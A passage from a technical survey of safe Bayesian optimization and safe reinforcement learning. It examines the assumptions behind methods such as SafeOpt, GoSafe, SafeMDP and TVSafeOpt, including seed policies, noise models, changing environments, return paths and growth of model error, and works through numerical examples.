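Noise would make this very slow. The prediction at 0.9 is 28 times the first value, minus 63 times the second, plus 36 times the third, which magnifies small errors. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, each seed setting needs more than 10,000 flights to bring two standard deviations of the prediction error within the 0.15 margin. In the bound by Amani and colleagues, the first phase likewise gets longer when the seed actions cover some direction poorly. In their simulations, the algorithm beat SafeOpt-style methods when the seed set was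 large and did badly when it was small.

For systems that move from state to state, the seed is often a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm whose starting policy meets the safety limit under every model of the system still considered possible. SBSRL, the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, requires such a policy to exist and to meet the limit with some margin. Both algorithms limit expected accumulated cost, so their guarantees are weaker than the hard safety requirement.

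### A larger norm bound can leave no safe policy

SBSRL's second assumption is that the difference between the true system and a prior model μ has norm at most B. The two therefore differ by at most B√k(z, z) at any state-action pair z. The third assumption is that at least one policy is safe under every system that stays within this distance of μ. Raising B makes the second assumption more likely to hold but the third harder to satisfy, because the starting policy must be safe under a larger set of systems.

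Suppose a robot on a track should stay within 1 metre of the centre. The prior model predicts that command u moves it from position x to x + u, with added random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Let √k(z, z) be 0.1 metres, so the model's error is at most 0.1·B metres per step. The robot makes ten moves, starting from the centre, and the expected number of positions outside the limits may not exceed 0.1.

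The most cautious policy is u = −x, which aims for the centre every time. In the worst system that B allows, the robot misses the centre by 0.1·B metres on every move, before noise:

| B | Largest model error | Expected positions outside the limits, worst case | Within the limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 m | 0.002 | yes |
| 5 | 0.5 m | 0.06 | yes |
| 6 | 0.6 m | 0.23 | no |
| 10 | 1.0 m | 5 | no |

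No other policy has a better worst case, because if a policy aims off-centre, some system in the set pushes the robot further in the same direction. When B is above about 5.3, no policy qualifies as a safe starting point.

Suppose the model's error has a norm of 7. The second assumption then requires B to be at least 7, and the third requires it to be at most about 5.3, so no value of B satisfies both and the theorem does not apply. The policy u = −x may still be safe on the real robot, for example if the model is wrong only at positions the robot rarely visits. If the model were exactly right, the expected number of positions outside the limits under this policy would be about 0.000006.

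The third assumption is stricter than it appears because it covers every system within the given distance of μ, including systems so rough that their difference from μ has a norm far above B.

A large B also makes SBSRL expensive to run. The algorithm tests each policy on randomly generated systems, and the number its theorem requires grows roughly like exp(B²/2) for each coordinate of the state. Going from B = 3 to B = 5 multiplies it by about 3,000 with one coordinate and by about 9 million with two. (The paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice.)

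If B is too large, the learner cannot move beyond its seed in SafeOpt and can be left without a seed in SBSRL. The remedy is a better prior model, from earlier data or a simulator, which makes a smaller B valid. SOOPER has a similar trade-off if the user specifies a bound on the gap between simulator and reality, because a larger bound is more likely to be true but may rule out every policy.

### Where seeds come from and how they go wrong

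The safe starting points are often settings that experts already use. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, start from such settings for mobile phone antennas, where testing one setting can take a day. They warn that a poor starting set can trap the search at a local optimum.

To get further, their algorithm borrows ten data points from the antenna that behaves most like the one it is tuning. In one example, the borrowed data opened up three separate safe regions. But the algorithm judges similarity on one parameter, such as beam width, and borrows data about another, such as tilt. Castell Blasco and Bouton say a poorly matched antenna may reduce the benefit. It could also make trials unsafe. A tilt that works well for one antenna might leave another's users without a signal, but the algorithm computes its confidence band as if the borrowed measurements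 came from the antenna being tuned.

Simulators and physical models are another source of safe seeds. Sukhija and colleagues add that a policy that barely moves a mobile robot could serve as the seed. It is easy to believe that such a policy is safe, but it may reveal little about how the robot behaves when it moves more. A more useful seed from a simulator is riskier, because a gait that just clears a simulated step will fail on a slightly higher real one.

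Past trials are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If crashes happen at random, 30 flights without one are compatible with a crash rate as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Conditions may also have changed since those flights.

One way to avoid doubts about the seed is to define safety relative to it, as the quadrotor team did. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) does the same for medicine by allowing a new treatment to be at most a set amount worse than standard care, which makes standard care safe by definition.

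The threshold is then uncertain, however, because nobody can observe how a patient on the new drug would have done on the old one. Avery and colleagues estimate this from past data. In their example, the data come from one hospital and the trial takes place at another with older patients. If standard care works better at the second hospital than the data suggest, the estimated threshold is too low and an inferior drug can pass. They correct for this by reweighting the data to match the new patients' ages, but reweighting works only for recorded differences. Their guarantee also permits a chosen rate of violations.

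If a seed is unsafe, the safety proof fails because its induction starts from the assumption that every seed is safe. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a seed's true score is −0.1. SafeOpt starts the seed's lower limit at 0 and never reduces it, so the seed stays in the safe set permanently. As long as the band and the slope limit are valid, the lower limit also never rises above 0, so the algorithm cannot use the seed to certify any other option. The only unsafe trials that result are therefore trials of the seed itself. The error would eventually show up as an upper limit below 0, but only after at least one unsafe trial.

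A larger seed set is more likely to include an unsafe action. If a user is 99.9 per cent sure that each of 66 seed actions is safe, and the errors are independent, there is a 6.4 per cent chance that at least one is unsafe.

### Crossing a gap with a backup controller

SafeOpt assumes that nobody can intervene once a trial has begun. But a robot trial lasts several seconds, long enough for a computer to monitor it and take over. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to test settings that it cannot certify as safe. If the robot comes close to a state from which no known controller is sure to keep it safe, the algorithm switches to a backup controller. If the trial finishes without a switch, the setting was safe, and it may lie in a new region.

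GoSafe first runs ordinary SafeOpt, then starts trials from different states to learn where its backup controllers work, and finally tries uncertified settings anywhere in the permitted range. Baumann and colleagues tested it on a pole balanced on a rotating arm, with two gains to tune. They ran 20 trials of SafeOpt and 100 trials to map the states before the wider search. Most of the uncertified settings triggered the backup, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A method that tolerates failures found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Baumann's team used a constant β of 3, so the safety theorem did not cover the GoSafe experiment.

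GoSafe is guaranteed to find the global optimum only if the best controller keeps the system in states from which the algorithm has learned to recover. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over before the algorithm can finish evaluating the best one.

Mapping the states becomes impractical beyond about three state dimensions. GoSafeOpt, the successor by Sukhija and colleagues, avoids the mapping by storing the states visited during safe trials. If a setting kept the robot safe from some state onwards, it will do so again from the same state, however the robot got there. An uncertified trial may continue at state x only if some stored setting a, with stored state xₛ, satisfies

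l(a) ≥ Lₓ · (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ)

Here l(a) is the lower limit on the setting's safety margin, Lₓ limits how fast safety changes with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the system can move between two measurements. With l(a) = 0.3, Lₓ = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, the robot must be within 0.10 of the stored state.

On the simulated arm where SafeOpt got stuck, GoSafeOpt found the second region and came within 0.007 of the best score from the grid search. On average, 99.9 per cent of its trials were safe. On a real arm moving near a wall, GoSafeOpt had no violations in three runs of 50 trials and found a better controller than a variant of SafeOpt did.

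GoSafeOpt still needs a safe seed, a norm bound and a slope limit for the settings. It also needs a slope limit for the state, Lₓ, and a bound on how far the state can move between measurements, Ξ. Safety must depend on the worst moment of a trial rather than on accumulated cost, because the parts before and after the switch to a backup policy could each stay within a cost limit but exceed it together. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest estimating Ξ from experiments with the safe starting policy, but that estimate could be too low, because an aggressive controller may move the robot faster.

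A backup controller is useful only if the danger is detected while it can still be avoided. It cannot restart a drone's motors after the firmware has cut them, or undo a pulse of current that has started a seizure.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes an algorithm that can reach separate regions without a backup. The algorithm accepts an option if an optimistic estimate of the option's safety, β standard deviations above the prediction, exceeds the threshold. The paper justifies this by noting that in many applications a certain share of options is safe even under random search. The guarantee applies to each trial separately, and the guaranteed probability of safety is below 50 per cent for any positive β.

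## Assuming informative measurements and a stable environment

The two remaining premises of the safety proof are that the noise is as assumed and that the system does not change between trials.

### How large measurement errors may be

The usual confidence band requires sub-Gaussian noise with a known constant R. In the definition that Fiedler and colleagues use, this means that for every number ν,

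E[ exp(ν εₜ) | everything before trial t ] ≤ exp(R²ν² / 2)

The two sides of the condition are equal for Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation R. The condition implies that the errors average zero and that the chance of an error larger than s in either direction is at most 2·exp(−s²/2R²). If R = 0.1, errors larger than 0.5 occur at most about 7 times in a million.

Assuming that noise is bounded, with a known limit E on the size of every error, is stricter than assuming it is sub-Gaussian. Zero-mean errors within E are always sub-Gaussian with R = E, but Gaussian errors are unbounded. The constant R enters the scaling factor β, while LoSBO subtracts E from every reading.

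Some real measurements have heavier tails. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* gives radar readings, lidar readings and network delays as examples. For a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, the left side of the definition is infinite, so no value of R satisfies it.

A single bad reading can lead the learner to certify settings that may be unsafe. With κ = 1, λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, B = 3 and δ = 0.01, as in the earlier examples, a threshold of 0 and L = 2, the band extends 0.73 on each side of the prediction after one flight. Suppose the true score is 0.1. An accurate reading gives a lower limit of −0.63, so the learner certifies nothing new. But if a sensor glitch produces a reading of 1.5, the lower limit is 0.76, and the learner certifies every setting within 0.38, although the true score justifies a distance of only 0.05.

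An error of about 0.73 is enough to push the lower limit above the true score. Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 practically never get that large. If the errors have the same standard deviation but follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, about one reading in 1,900 is too high by at least that much. The chance of at least one such reading in 30 flights is 1.6 per cent, which is more than δ.

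Repeating the flight would expose the glitch. After four more readings of 0.1 at the same setting, the new band would lie entirely below the old lower limit. But SafeOpt picks the setting with the widest band, so it would fly the newly certified settings first.

A user can partly check the noise assumption in advance by flying the seed setting many times and comparing the spread of the readings with R. This reveals an R that is far too small but is unlikely to reveal rare glitches, because the user would need about 5,700 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-1,900 error. The noise may also be larger at settings the learner has not tried yet.

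### Replacing R with a noise model

The algorithm in the scenario-programming paper, published in December 2025, does not need R. The user instead supplies a noise model from which a computer can draw random errors. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of errors and uses the largest as its limit on the real error. With the paper's settings and one unknown function, it needs 71 draws in the first round and 158 in the hundredth.

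The theorem guarantees a safe run with 90 per cent probability, at 99.9 per cent confidence over the random draws. It still requires the function's norm and a safe seed. The theorem applies the 90 per cent to the whole run, but its proof limits the noise with that probability only in each round separately.

The band also covers the case where all errors point in the same direction, so repeated flights at one setting cannot narrow it much below the noise limit, whereas the sub-Gaussian band keeps narrowing. The paper does not prove that exploration always ends.

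With small uniform noise, the new method performed about as well as the standard one. A second test used noise from a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and the noise grew with the setting. Only the standard method made unsafe trials. However, it ran with R = 0.00001, while the noise at a setting of 0.5 had a standard deviation of 0.11. The test shows what happens when R is thousands of times too small, but gives little evidence about the standard method with a generous R. The new method also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm in 200 trials without a violation, but this test assumed Gaussian noise.

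### A margin that shrinks before failure

Suppose a motor fails at 120 °C, and its peak temperature rises by at most 100 °C per unit of load. A trial at load 0.6 reaches 100 °C, which leaves a margin of 20 °C, so loads up to 0.8 are safe. As the motor gets hotter, the margin shrinks and the learner takes smaller steps.

Without the thermometer, each trial shows only whether the motor broke. The temperature still changes as smoothly as before, but after a successful trial at 0.6 the learner knows only that the margin there was above zero, possibly by just a hundredth of a degree. Without a known margin, the learner cannot use the slope limit to certify any higher load. Repeating the trial does not help, because the motor survives every time.

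Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, make the same comparison for a safety function known to be linear. For example, if settings 0.1 to 0.4 score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the line reaches zero at 0.6, so 0.5 is safe. If the same four trials return only the label "safe", the boundary could lie anywhere above 0.4.

Their algorithm, SABRE, asks a person whether uncertain actions are safe instead of trying them. A cleaning robot, for instance, takes only actions that every remaining candidate for the safety function classifies as safe. Between episodes, a person labels the uncertain actions in the places the robot has seen, including actions it did not take. The person can say that rolling forward at the top of the stairs would be unsafe, so the robot never has to try it. SABRE is certain to avoid unsafe actions if the labels are correct,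 the true safety function is among the candidates, and the robot starts with a policy known to be safe.

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, instead assume a hidden graded score behind the labels. The score is a weighted sum of known features, and the chance of a "safe" label rises with it. With the usual logistic curve, a score of 4.6 gives a safe label 99 per cent of the time and a score of 6.9 gives one 99.9 per cent of the time. Over 100 trials, these scores produce an average of 1 and 0.1 unsafe labels respectively, so a run of safe labels gives little information about how high the score is. If unsafe labels record real failures, the learner has to incur failures to estimate the score more precisely.

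Measuring the temperature is also not enough if nobody knows the temperature at which the motor fails. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) studied this case with a four-legged robot learning to jump. Height and motor current were measured only for successful jumps, and failed jumps were recorded simply as failures. The model estimated the unknown threshold from both successful and failed jumps, and the robot learned to jump significantly higher than with manual tuning. But successful jumps only show that the threshold lies above the values measured so far, so the method needs failures to locate it. Marco and colleagues intend the method for failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

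Designers can sometimes build a graded measurement from all-or-nothing events. For mobile phone antennas, Castell Blasco and Bouton count the users with an acceptable signal. This count can fall gradually as the antenna tilts, although each user who loses the signal has already suffered the harm.

A signal that is only pass or fail is easy to recognize before the first trial, but a graded signal that misses the relevant danger is harder to notice. For example, a motor can stay cool while a crack grows in its shaft, so the thermometer readings from safe trials look the same with or without the crack.

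### Harm that appears later

A measurement at the end of a trial can also miss harm that appears later. Suppose a clinic tries one dose a day and a side effect appears after 14 days. By then, at least 13 more patients may have received doses that the algorithm certified from the early results.

Delayed harm violates the model's assumption that measurement errors average zero. If a dose's true score is −0.2 counting the side effect, but same-day readings average 0.5, the average error is 0.7. Testing more patients then narrows the band around the wrong value. The learner could wait 14 days before using each result, but 30 sequential trials would take 420 days. Without that wait, a user can detect the problem in time only if something measurable, such as a blood marker, changes before the harm occurs.

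The delay can be much shorter. Wachi and colleagues note that even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action left in a car doing 100 km/h one metre from a wall. Such a car needs roughly 40 metres to stop under hard braking, so the crash became unavoidable while the distance to the wall still seemed safe. Subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the wall gives a margin that reaches zero while the car can still stop.

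One trial can also affect the next. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, left a buffer time between flights, but the previous controller settings still influenced the next flight. The score then depends on the order of the trials as well as the setting, which violates the proof's assumptions.

### Gradual change

Wear, weather and new users can all change f, so a setting certified as safe last week may be unsafe today. SafeOpt's safe set never shrinks, so the setting stays in it.

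Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, add a limit on the rate of change:

|f(x, t+1) − f(x, t)| ≤ L(t) for every setting x

The user must know L(t) for every round. TVSafeOpt widens each old band by this amount every round before combining it with the new one, and subtracts L(t) again when it certifies settings. Suppose the lower limit at a setting is 0.4, the slope limit is 2, and f can change by at most 0.05 per round. From that setting, the algorithm can at first certify others up to 0.175 away. After four rounds without new information, the distance falls to 0.075, and after eight rounds, its lower limit is too low to certify even the setting itself.

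TVSafeOpt stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, given this limit, a slope limit, a norm bound that covers time as well as settings, and a safe seed. It is guaranteed to find a good setting only once f stops changing. The algorithm stops if the safe set becomes empty, which is acceptable for test flights but not for a plant that must keep running.

In a synthetic test, the safe region moved so far that the seed itself became unsafe. SafeOpt kept classifying the seed as safe, while TVSafeOpt's safe sets stayed inside the true region in the rounds that Li and colleagues show. In a simulated station with three gas compressors and changing demand, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9 per cent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but covered 40 per cent less of the true safe region, and its cumulative regret was 74.9 per cent higher. Some unsafe settings remained, so Li and colleagues' claim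 that the case study confirms safety is too strong. Because the slope and rate limits are hard to estimate in practice, they also describe a version without them, which the safety theorem does not cover.

If the cause of the change is measurable, the learner can include it as an extra input, called a context. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a climate controller whose best settings depend on the outside temperature. The algorithm computes the safe set only for the current temperature. The learner must measure the context before the trial, and the context must stay roughly constant during it. Li and colleagues point out that earlier safety analyses also assume a separate seed set for each context, so the controller would need a separate safe starting point for its first heatwave.

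Research on reinforcement learning has the same gap. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard safe methods typically assume a constant or slowly changing environment. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) notes that these methods often treat the constraints as fixed. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes forecasting the context and setting new constraints before conditions change. This can work only for changes that the forecast anticipates.

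### Sudden change

Holzapfel and colleagues consider abrupt but infrequent changes and call guaranteeing safety under arbitrary changes an ill-posed problem. Their algorithm, ETSO, compares each flight's score with the model's prediction. If the difference is too large, it discards all data except the latest flight's, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again. A single glitch can trigger the same reset, which delays exploration without making it less safe.

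The guarantee assumes that the backup controller works under all conditions, that ETSO detects every relevant change, and that the drone survives the first flight after each change. The last assumption is needed because ETSO detects a change from its effect on a flight, and that flight still uses a setting chosen for the old conditions.

The team tuned four gains of a small quadcopter and then changed the gains of its attitude controller, which has the same effect as a wrong value for the drone's moment of inertia. A version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring crashed in all 50 simulated runs and in 2 of 10 runs on the real drone. ETSO did not crash in either setting. Both algorithms used the constant β = 2, so the crashes do not show how SafeOpt would have performed with a valid band before the change. After the change, SafeOpt's theorem would not have applied with any β.

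Avery and colleagues' algorithm monitors patients' recorded characteristics for changes in the patient population. If these characteristics shift suddenly, the algorithm pauses and reweights its past data. If they drift gradually, it gives more weight to recent data and assigns standard care at every other step to keep that data current. This can catch a change in the recorded characteristics before it harms anyone.

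If the system changes gradually, repeated flights at the current setting can reveal the change in time. With a margin of 0.4 and a drift of at most 0.05 per round, the user has at least eight rounds to notice. A sudden change can use up the whole margin between two flights. An adversary can also wait until a test has finished and then change the system, a case that SafeOpt's guarantee does not cover.

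## Guarantees for sequences of actions

In the problems so far, every trial started afresh, so the learner could go straight to any certified setting. But a rover on Mars has to drive to a place before measuring it, and its current position limits where it can go next. A spot can be level and firm but still lie at the bottom of a crater that the rover cannot climb out of.

### States with no way out

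The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The next state depends only on the present state and action. In the safe version, the safety function must be at least h in every state the system passes through, including those on the way to a measurement.

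*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) illustrates how a state above the threshold can still be off limits, either because every action in it leads to a state that could be unsafe or because every route to it passes through such a state.

A state is returnable if some sequence of actions leads from it back to a known safe set, passing only through safe states. Most early exploration proofs assumed ergodicity, a much stronger property of the whole environment, which requires that some policy lead from any state to any other with probability 1. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, a mountain with a valley that has no lift is not ergodic, but a skier can still explore it by staying on slopes that lead to a lift.

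### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel require that, if the agent is recalled, some return policy brings it back to its start with at least a chosen probability. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment, which they represent as a probability distribution over possible transition rules. The agent must choose one return policy without knowing which rules are true.

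Labelling each state and action as safe or unsafe is simpler but inadequate, because safety also depends on how often the agent uses them. If a ledge gives way in 1 per cent of crossings, a rover that crosses once is fairly safe, while one that crosses 100 times has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Requiring only that a way back exist under every possible transition rule is also inadequate, because the agent may not know which rule is true. If the exit is on the left under one rule and on the right under another, a way back exists under both, but an agent that doesn't know which rule is true could take a fatal wrong turn.

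Planning with the average transition rule is also misleading. Suppose a rover is 80 per cent sure that it can climb a ramp, and if it can't, every attempt will fail. In the average model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to climb the ramp eventually, although its true chance is only 0.8.

Moldovan and Abbeel's NP-hardness proof translates a logical formula into a map. The formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must hold. The way home crosses one layer of states per clause, with one state for each of the clause's three terms. The agent can leave a state only if its term is true, but it does not know which variables are true. It has some chance of getting home if and only if some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

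Their stricter, computable condition uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move, which gives a lower limit on the true probability of return. If a move either always works or never works, and the probability that it works is q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q) per attempt. On the ramp this is 0.32. Under the average model, the expected number of attempts is 1.25, so the penalties add up to 0.40 and the lower limit is 0.60. The true probability of failure is 0.20, so the method overestimates it by a factor of two. A rover programmed to require a 70 per cent chance of return would not take this ramp, although the true chance is 80 per cent.

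They tested the method on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into squares of 20 metres. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter craters that it could not leave. It explored for 15,000 steps:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
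| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety rule learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 98 per cent chance of return under the average model did just as badly. Unlike in the trade-off between safety and regret, a safety rule that kept the rover from getting stuck also helped it explore.

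The guarantee is weaker than the hard safety requirement. The rover plans again after every step, and the required probability applies to each plan, not to the whole run. If every plan carried the full 2 per cent risk allowed, independently of the others, the chance of still having a way back would fall below half after 35 steps. The probability is also an average over the assumed distribution of terrains. Turchetta and colleagues add that the method does not guarantee how much it will explore.

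### Known moves and an unknown hazard

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* makes the problem easier by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. Only the safety function is unknown, and it has a slope limit L and a norm bound B, as in SafeOpt. The algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to its safe set only if the state passes three tests:

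1. **Safe.** Some state in the previous set certifies s by SafeOpt's test.
2. **Reachable.** One action leads to s from a state in the previous set.
3. **Returnable.** Some sequence of actions leads from s back to the previous set through states that pass the safety test.

Since the agent knows the transitions, it can find the returnable states by working backwards. It starts with the previous set, adds every certified state that has an action leading into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add.

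Suppose a rover's safe set contains sites A and B, and the rover can drive between them in both directions. It can also slide from B down to C. From C it can only go to D, and from D it can drive to A or E. From E it can only return to D.

| Site | Passes the safety test | One move from A or B | Way back through certified sites | Joins the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | yes | yes | no | no |
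| D | no | no | yes | no |
| E | yes | no | no | no |

C is safe to stand on, but the rover would have to leave it through D, which may be unsafe. If more measurements at A and B certify D as safe, C passes all three tests and joins the set. D is one move from C, so it joins in the next round, and E joins in the round after that.

If the band and slope limit are valid and safe routes connect the seed states, then with probability at least 1 − δ SafeMDP visits no unsafe state. It also finds every state that it could certify, reach and return from if it knew the safety values to within ε. The bound on exploration time has the same form as SafeOpt's and counts measurements, not distance. The rover may have to drive a long way between two measurements, since the most uncertain state can be at the other end of the safe set. Turchetta and colleagues later made the expansion faster with an algorithm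 called GoOSE. On a chain of m states in which each certifies the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds and GoOSE needs one.

In a simulation on another Martian map, 120 by 70 metres, a rover using SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds and stayed out of a crater. Without the returnability test, the rover never attempted a slope that was too steep, but it quickly reached a spot from which it had no safe move. With the returnability test but no safety test, it drove over the crater's edge.

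The theorem did not cover this run because the team used a constant scaling factor and relied on the confidence band alone to certify moves. They also tuned the kernel's settings to get both safety and good exploration, which is possible on a map but not on Mars, where each bad setting could destroy a rover.

### Unknown dynamics and Lyapunov functions

For many machines, the effect of an action is itself unknown. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the next state is h(x, u) + g(x, u), where x is the current state, u is the action, h is a known approximate model (not the safety threshold) and g is its unknown error. The method learns g with a Gaussian process. Safety means staying in the region of attraction, a set of states that the system never leaves under the current policy and from which it eventually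 reaches its goal.

A Lyapunov function makes it possible to verify such a region without simulating whole runs. It assigns each state x a number v(x) that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good choice. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c except the goal, those states form a region of attraction, because v keeps falling and the system can't reach states where v exceeds c.

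The true next state is uncertain, so the algorithm uses an upper limit u⁺(x) on the value of v there. It also cannot check infinitely many states. It checks a grid, in which every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, and requires

u⁺(x) < v(x) − K · τ, with K = L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v

L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. The change in v over one step varies by at most K per unit of distance between states, so the margin Kτ covers the states between grid points.

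For example, let x be a robot's distance from the centre of a track, with v(x) = |x|, K = 4 and τ = 0.01, which makes the margin 0.04. At x = 0.6, the model predicts a next position of 0.3 ± 0.1. The upper limit of 0.4 is below 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56, so this point passes. At x = 1, where the robot has no data, the prediction is 0.5 ± 0.5. The upper limit of 1.0 is above 0.96, so this point fails and the verified region must end before x = 1. Very close to the centre, v is smaller than the margin, so no grid point can pass. Safety there depends on the starting policy, which the designer must already know to be stable.

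The robot may explore with any action whose worst predicted outcome is inside the region, because the current policy can bring it back from there. Predicting one step ahead is therefore enough for a guarantee with no time limit. As data accumulate, the algorithm improves the policy and enlarges the region.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated upright pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the verified region had grown considerably, the neural network controller performed much better than the starting policy, and the pendulum had never fallen. The team fixed the band at two standard deviations, so the guarantee held only for each state separately.

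The theory also assumes a known Lyapunov function, motion without random disturbances, and a robot that can reach whichever state in the region is most informative. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit any practical exploration scheme.

### Planning the way back

A learner can plan each trip so that it ends somewhere safe, instead of verifying a whole region. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues do this for a vehicle with known dynamics among unknown obstacles. Each plan starts in a known safe set, visits a state where the safety function is uncertain by at least ε, and returns to the safe set within a fixed time. The lower bound on the safety function must be at least zero along the whole path. When no such plan is left, exploration is complete to within ε. Their bound on the number of measurements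 does not depend on a grid, unlike SafeMDP's, which depends on the number of states in its grid.

After each measurement, the faster algorithm, SageMPC, makes a new plan from the current position instead of driving back. The new plan must also end in the safe set. If SageMPC finds no such plan, it can follow the rest of the old one, which remains valid because the certified area never shrinks.

Full exploration requires a system that can turn back. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can rotate only anticlockwise, with an obstacle in its path. Finding where the obstacle begins requires moving the pendulum close to it, and the pendulum then cannot go back. Their theorem excludes such systems but covers many cars, wheeled robots and drones. In 40 simulated runs of a wheeled robot, all versions of the algorithm explored everything they could safely reach without violating a safety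 constraint. However, the confidence band extended only about 1.7 standard deviations on each side. The team also drew the obstacles at random from a Gaussian process, so the model suited the task unusually well.

### How a small model error grows

If the dynamics are unknown, a planned return path depends on a chain of predictions, each starting from the last. Let f be the true system under a fixed policy, and let f̂ be the model, whose prediction one step ahead is wrong by at most e. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, and let dₜ be the distance between the true and the predicted state after t steps. Both start from the same state, so d₀ = 0. Then

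dₜ₊₁ = |f(xₜ) − f̂(x̂ₜ)| ≤ |f(xₜ) − f(x̂ₜ)| + |f(x̂ₜ) − f̂(x̂ₜ)| ≤ L · dₜ + e

The system multiplies the old error by up to L, and the model adds a new error of up to e. After T steps,

d_T ≤ e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e · (L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

For L = 1, the sum is simply T · e. The table gives the number by which e is multiplied:

| L | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
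| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | 2.1 million |
| 1.1 | 16 | 138,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴² |

With L = 1.1, an error of 1 millimetre per step can become 138 metres after 100 steps. To predict the position to within a metre, the model must be accurate to about 0.007 millimetres at every step. The bound is exact when, at every step, the system multiplies its position by 1.1 and the model errs by e in the same direction. It is usually too pessimistic for real machines, because the model's errors partly cancel and L describes only the worst pair of states.

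*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to explore when the dynamics are unknown. Its algorithm, SageDynX, requires every plan to return to the safe set under all models that fit the data. Among such plans, it picks one that would visit an uncertain state under at least one of those models. If the system follows the plan closely, it reaches the uncertain state and learns something there. If it strays further than the bound allows for a small model error, the error must have been larger somewhere along the way, so the trip was also informative.

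The argument works only if the target state is uncertain enough. The required uncertainty includes the sum from the table multiplied by the combined size of the model error and the largest random disturbance. More data can reduce the model error but not the disturbance. With L = 1.1, a horizon of 100 steps and disturbances of 1 millimetre, the requirement can be so high that no state meets it, and the algorithm stops immediately. It has then explored completely, but only to a tolerance too coarse to be useful. The algorithm remains safe because it checks plans against every plausible model, but long plans rarely pass this check. SafeOpt has a similar problem when L or B is very large, because the bound is valid but too pessimistic for the learner to explore beyond where it started.

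### When feedback removes the problem

The constant L in the formula depends on both the system and its controller. If a system's next position is 1.1·x + u and the commands u are fixed in advance, L is 1.1. With the feedback rule u = −0.3·x, the next position is 0.8·x, so L is 0.8. Old errors then shrink by a fifth at every step, and the total error never exceeds e / (1 − 0.8) = 5e, however long the run. The learner can still explore by adding a planned input to the feedback rule, which leaves L at 0.8.

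A designer cannot see this from separate worst-case constants for the system and the controller. The expression L_f · (L_π + 1), which Berkenkamp and colleagues use in their margin, gives 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43 for the same example, because it does not account for the controller pushing against the drift. To show that L is below 1, the designer has to analyse the system and the controller together, and needs to know the effect of a command reasonably well. If the command were only a fifth as strong as expected, the feedback rule would give 1.1 − 0.06 = 1.04, and errors would grow again.

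The choice of distance measure also matters. A cart moving away from its target keeps moving away briefly after the controller starts to brake, so its position error can grow before it shrinks. A suitable weighted combination of position and velocity may still shrink at every step.

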